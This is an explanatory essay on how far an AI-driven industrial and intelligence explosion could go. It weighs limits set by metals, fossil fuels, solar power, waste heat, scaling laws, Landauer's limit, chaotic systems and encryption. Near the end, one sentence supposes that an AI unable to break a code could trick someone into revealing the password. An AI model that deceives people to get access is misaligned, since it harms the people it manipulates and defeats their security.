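Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. But smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, as much as an American home uses in about 17 months.

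Costlier metals would barely slow growth at first, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder calculates that realistic increases in metal costs over the first several doublings would lower his growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02. His estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, or 3.3 doublings, and he expects simple extrapolation to stop working for copper at about that point. Later doublings would depend on substitutes, recycling, or new sources such as the metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor.

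Oil would run short much sooner. People have already used about half of the 3.1 trillion recoverable barrels. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building today's factories, roads and other capital. The remaining 1.5 trillion would be enough to build three more economies like today's if nobody used oil for anything else. After including the fuel people would burn in the meantime, he finds only enough for the economy to double. Gas could support eight to ten times today's capital and coal far more, and chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel. But burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

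An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly at first. These are Binder's growth rates with plants running day and night, before construction lags and human consumption:

| Source of energy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
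| Solar with four hours of storage, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of storage, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

Four hours of storage won't last through the night, so a system that relied only on solar power would grow more slowly still. In his later article, Binder says an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one. That pace may be temporary, because if his thin solar film worked, energy would no longer be the slowest part of the economy to reproduce.

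The film also has material limits. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power the world uses now. Seawater contains far more iodine, and other designs may not need caesium. By Binder's figures, a 1,000-terawatt system needs 884 million tonnes of copper, and identified deposits hold 1,500 million. Those deposits would run out with panels on just over a quarter of the land, rather than most of it as Binder thinks, unless engineers used aluminium or miners found the deposits that geologists think remain.

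### How many doublings are left?

Energy gives a firmer limit than metals do, because industry can recycle copper but can't reuse energy that has turned into low-temperature heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If power use grew in proportion to output, it would reach the limits in the table after a small number of doublings.

| Limit | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years | Years at 3% growth |
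|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1,200 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 140 |
| Binder's solar film on all land | 6,000 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 190 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 12–13 | 13 | 25 | 290 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 | 44 | 88 | 1,000 |

After about six doublings, waste heat becomes a problem for the climate. Nearly all the power that people use ends up as heat. If 1,200 terawatts came from fission or fusion, the Earth would have to shed 1% more heat than it now absorbs from the Sun. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.6°C. Extra water vapour and melting ice could raise that to nearly 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. The next doubling would roughly double the warming from waste heat.

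Solar power adds much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, though dark panels absorb more than the pale desert sand they cover. Solar power also needs space. Binder's film would have to cover every field, forest and city to deliver 6,000 terawatts, and floating it on the oceans too would add only another doubling or two.

Better efficiency would let output grow more than power use. Halving the energy needed for the same work would allow one extra doubling of output. Heavy industry has little left to gain, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that physics requires. Computing may have much more room to improve, though it also has limits.

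Industry could keep growing by moving into space. A shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun could capture all of the Sun's light. If the collectors were as thin as Binder's film, they would weigh about two fifths as much as the Moon, so the solar system contains enough material. But the builders would have to mine and launch it, and nobody has yet built a factory on the Moon. Distance would also cause delays, because light takes 17 minutes to cross such a shell and cargo would take weeks or months.

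After the Sun, the nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. Nothing travels faster than light, so an industry that spread outwards for *t* years could reach at most the stars inside a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years. The volume of that sphere is

*V* = (4/3)π*t*³

in cubic light-years. Available resources therefore grow with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. To double them, the industry has to expand for 26% longer than it already has. The doubling takes 26 years after the first century and 260 years after the first millennium. Suppose instead that an economy already using all of the Sun's power tried to keep doubling every year. Fourteen years later it would need the power of 16,000 Suns, when its fastest ships could have reached a few dozen stars at most.

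Even large errors in these estimates of the limits would hardly change when growth ended. If the Earth could support ten times as much industry as the table's estimate, an economy that doubled every year would reach the new limit 3.3 years later. Even 3% annual growth in power use would overheat the planet within a few centuries. On Earth, the economy could double every year for perhaps a decade, or every two years for perhaps two decades.

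Those few doublings would still change how people live. A supply of 1,200 terawatts would provide about 150 kilowatts for each person alive today, which is 60 times the current world average and about 16 times the American average.

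## Would AI's abilities then be unlimited?

More factories could allow more copies of an AI to run, and could help each copy think faster, think better, and do more in the world. People call all four of these "ability", but extra machines don't raise them equally.

Extra copies help most when a problem has many possible answers and it is easy to check each one. If every copy has the same independent chance *p* of finding a working design, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

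1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each copy of a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a thousand copies and 99% with 5,000. But if the problem is beyond the model, each copy's chance is zero and no number of copies will solve it. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chances are lower than these.

Speed is harder to increase. A language model usually writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. Spreading the work over more chips helps only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results at every step and no signal travels more than 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

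Developers can improve an AI's thinking by training a larger model or letting it think for longer, and both take more chips. Robots, laboratories and telescopes would let an AI do more in the world even if it never got smarter, just as a workshop lets an average engineer build things that a brilliant one couldn't build without tools.

### How industry feeds back into AI

If automated industry built more chip plants and power stations, developers could train better models, and those models could design machines that build the next chip plants faster. For now, construction limits the speed of this cycle, because building a chip plant takes years while training a model takes months.

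Forethought divides the ways in which AI can improve itself into three loops.

| Loop | What AI does | What has to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms and training data | Nothing |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | New or converted production lines |
| Chip production | Makes more chips | Chip plants, their equipment and power stations |

Only the chip-production loop needs an industrial explosion. How much that explosion would matter for AI depends partly on how far the software loop could go without it.

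Researchers describe the strength of the software loop with *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and with an *r* of 0.6, about 59% more.

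Estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above 1, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson's best guess in March 2025 was that the software loop would fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

A shortage of chips could stop the loop from accelerating, because some algorithms bring large gains only when developers train bigger models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where software improves only half as fast without growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. That would halve *r* from 1.2 to 0.6, and Forethought accepts that this could block a software-only explosion. Building more chips would remove the obstacle, so an industrial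 explosion might restart a stalled software loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops that reinforce each other. Progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the equation for robots, the infinite result shows that the model must fail at some point. The model can show that growth might accelerate, but not how capable AI would become.

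### How much does ability rise with computing power?

Developers measure a language model's error, or loss, by how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Over the range they have tested, the loss follows a simple formula:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* / *C*^*α*

*C* is the training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to the results. *L*∞ is the error that would remain with infinite compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could always guess the next word of a novel. The rest of the error is avoidable, and with an *α* of 0.1 it shrinks like this:

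| Training compute | Avoidable error left |
|---|---|
| Today's | 100% |
| 10 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 1 million times | 25% |
| 1 billion times | 13% |

Each halving of AI's avoidable error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If the supply of chips doubled every year, that error would halve in ten years and halve again in the next ten.

The exponent varies between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while an influential earlier study found 0.154. At 0.154, halving the avoidable error would take about 90 times the compute. Studies that leave out *L*∞ mostly get about 0.05, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Succi, Coveney and Hansen argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) that with exponents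 this small, continued scaling would take an unsustainable amount of energy.

As an extreme case, suppose AI chips use 30 gigawatts today. Giving them all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would multiply their computing power by about four million, which would remove 78% of the avoidable error if the formula still held. It might not hold that far, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local empirical model rather than a universal law.

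But a small fall in error can make a large difference to what an AI can do. A worker who makes a mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job without one. If the worker makes half as many mistakes, the same is true of a 138-step job. Prediction error and mistakes at work won't necessarily fall together, but the example shows why a slow improvement in one measure can look fast in another.

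The returns to compute look much better when measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared OpenAI's research compute with the length of software tasks its models could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. Between 2018 and 2025, the two grew at nearly the same exponential rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length.

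That model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on the number of researchers, so it rules out a software-only explosion from the start. Using OpenAI's spending plans, Whitfill and colleagues projected that slower compute growth would delay AI that could do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Both dates may be too late, because they are based on a trend in which the length of tasks AI could do doubled every seven months. In January 2026 METR, the organisation that measures this length, estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

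### Where did recent progress come from?

Compute seems to explain most of the improvement in the best models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training compute. The best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements in algorithms across the industry were equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase.

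The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the growth, because it starts from Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model that almost certainly took far more compute to train. The study also shows that returns shrink near the top of a test. Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%. Because scores on such a test can't exceed 100%, they can't show whether ability itself has a limit.

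Progress in algorithms also depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods, and found that all the improvements they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. When they extrapolated to the compute typically used for notable models in 2023, which was well below what the very largest used, the estimated gain since 2012 rose to 3,360-fold. Two changes that help more in larger models accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI warns that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figures could be far off.

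Better data may have mattered more than better model designs. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In small models, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But small models benefit more from carefully chosen text, and Dwarkesh thinks the newer methods were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

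None of these studies fully covers reinforcement learning, which Dwarkesh credits with many of the gains of the past two years. Epoch AI's best guess is that all software progress, including better data, cuts the compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about ten each year. The uncertainty is large, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50.

Past improvements to training data may be hard to repeat once AI is better than human experts. So far, developers have largely filtered what people wrote or paid experts to demonstrate their work. Beyond expert level, an AI would have to produce better examples than any person could, which takes more compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. This argument works well for mathematics and programming but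 less well for work such as running a company, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

### What do physics and mathematics rule out?

The amount of computing has a physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would therefore pay for about 4 × 10³⁷ erasures a second.

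That would be enough for the Earth to run about five billion simulated brains for every person alive, if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, and each calculation erases 1,000 bits. At 1,000 bits per calculation, an H100 chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, so chips could double in efficiency about 18 more times. Colder chips would have a lower minimum, but on Earth, refrigerating them would use at least as much energy as it saved.

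Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit, because the limit applies to erasing information and not to calculating. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In practice, reversible circuits lose some energy at each step, but less if they run more slowly. If the loss is proportional to speed, four times as many circuits running at half speed would do twice as much work with the same power. This would allow more copies of an AI, but each would run half as fast. The total amount of computation would still be finite, because circuits take material to build and computers have to erase bits when they correct errors.

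For some problems, even this much computing would hardly help. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*M*/*e*)

days, where *e* is the starting error and *M* the largest error that the user can tolerate. With a *d* of two days, each extra day of forecast needs measurements 1.4 times as precise, and 20 extra days need them to be 1,000 times as precise. The real atmosphere may be worse, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

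Other problems take exponentially more work as they get larger. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. Suppose a computer used all the sunlight the Earth absorbs and erased only one bit for each key it tried. On average it would find a 128-bit key in four seconds, but a 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10²¹ times the age of the universe. An AI might find a flaw in the cipher that makes guessing unnecessary, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Mathematicians have proved that some other problems have no such shortcut. Perfect play in chess, for example, takes exponentially more work as the board gets larger.

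People can often manage without a perfect answer. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through 1,000 towns if its software can find one that is nearly as short. Exponential difficulty therefore holds AI back less in planning and engineering than in codebreaking, where a nearly correct key is useless.

Thinking also can't supply facts that nobody has observed, such as the measurements that Amodei says particle physicists lack. Similarly, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and halving that margin takes 4,000 people, however clever the analyst is.

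Forethought expects AI to invent ways of learning a job from no more examples than a person needs, so developers could collect the data for most jobs within months. AI would then need less observation, but still some. Unlike chips, factories could help provide it by making more sensors and laboratory equipment.

### Unlimited for practical purposes?

Someone who believes in unlimited AI could accept all of these limits and reply that they are too remote to matter. An AI that can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still build flood defences. If it can't break a code, it may be able to trick someone into revealing the password. Humans and chimpanzees face the same laws of physics, but human abilities would look almost unlimited to a chimpanzee. An AI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees might find a way around nearly any obstacle we could name.

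This is a strong reply for goals that can be fully met. Curing a particular disease, designing a cheap house or running a steelworks without people takes a fixed amount of skill, and any ability beyond that makes no difference. If AI had enough skill for everything people wanted done, the limit on its ability would have little practical importance.

The reply is weaker where people want as much of something as possible. Even a perfect engineer, for example, could at most halve the energy that the best aluminium plants use. The reply also fails for some records of the past. If every copy of an ancient book has rotted away and nobody quoted it, no AI can recover the text.

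It fails most clearly in contests between equals. Chess ratings use a formula in which a player's expected score depends only on the difference *d* between the two players' ratings:

*S* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points higher than an opponent can expect to score 91%. If both players improve by 1,000 points, the stronger one can still expect 91%, and two equally rated players who improve by the same amount can still expect 50% each. Companies competing for the same customers, or armies for the same territory, would be in a similar position if they all had equally good AI. Each might be far more capable than any company or army today and still lose half the time.

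Superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory even against a much weaker opponent. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can force a draw against any player. Defence also sometimes takes less effort than attack. Adding one bit to an encryption key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the work of an attacker who has to guess the key. If both sides had a million times as much computing power, the defender could cancel the attacker's gain by adding 20 bits.
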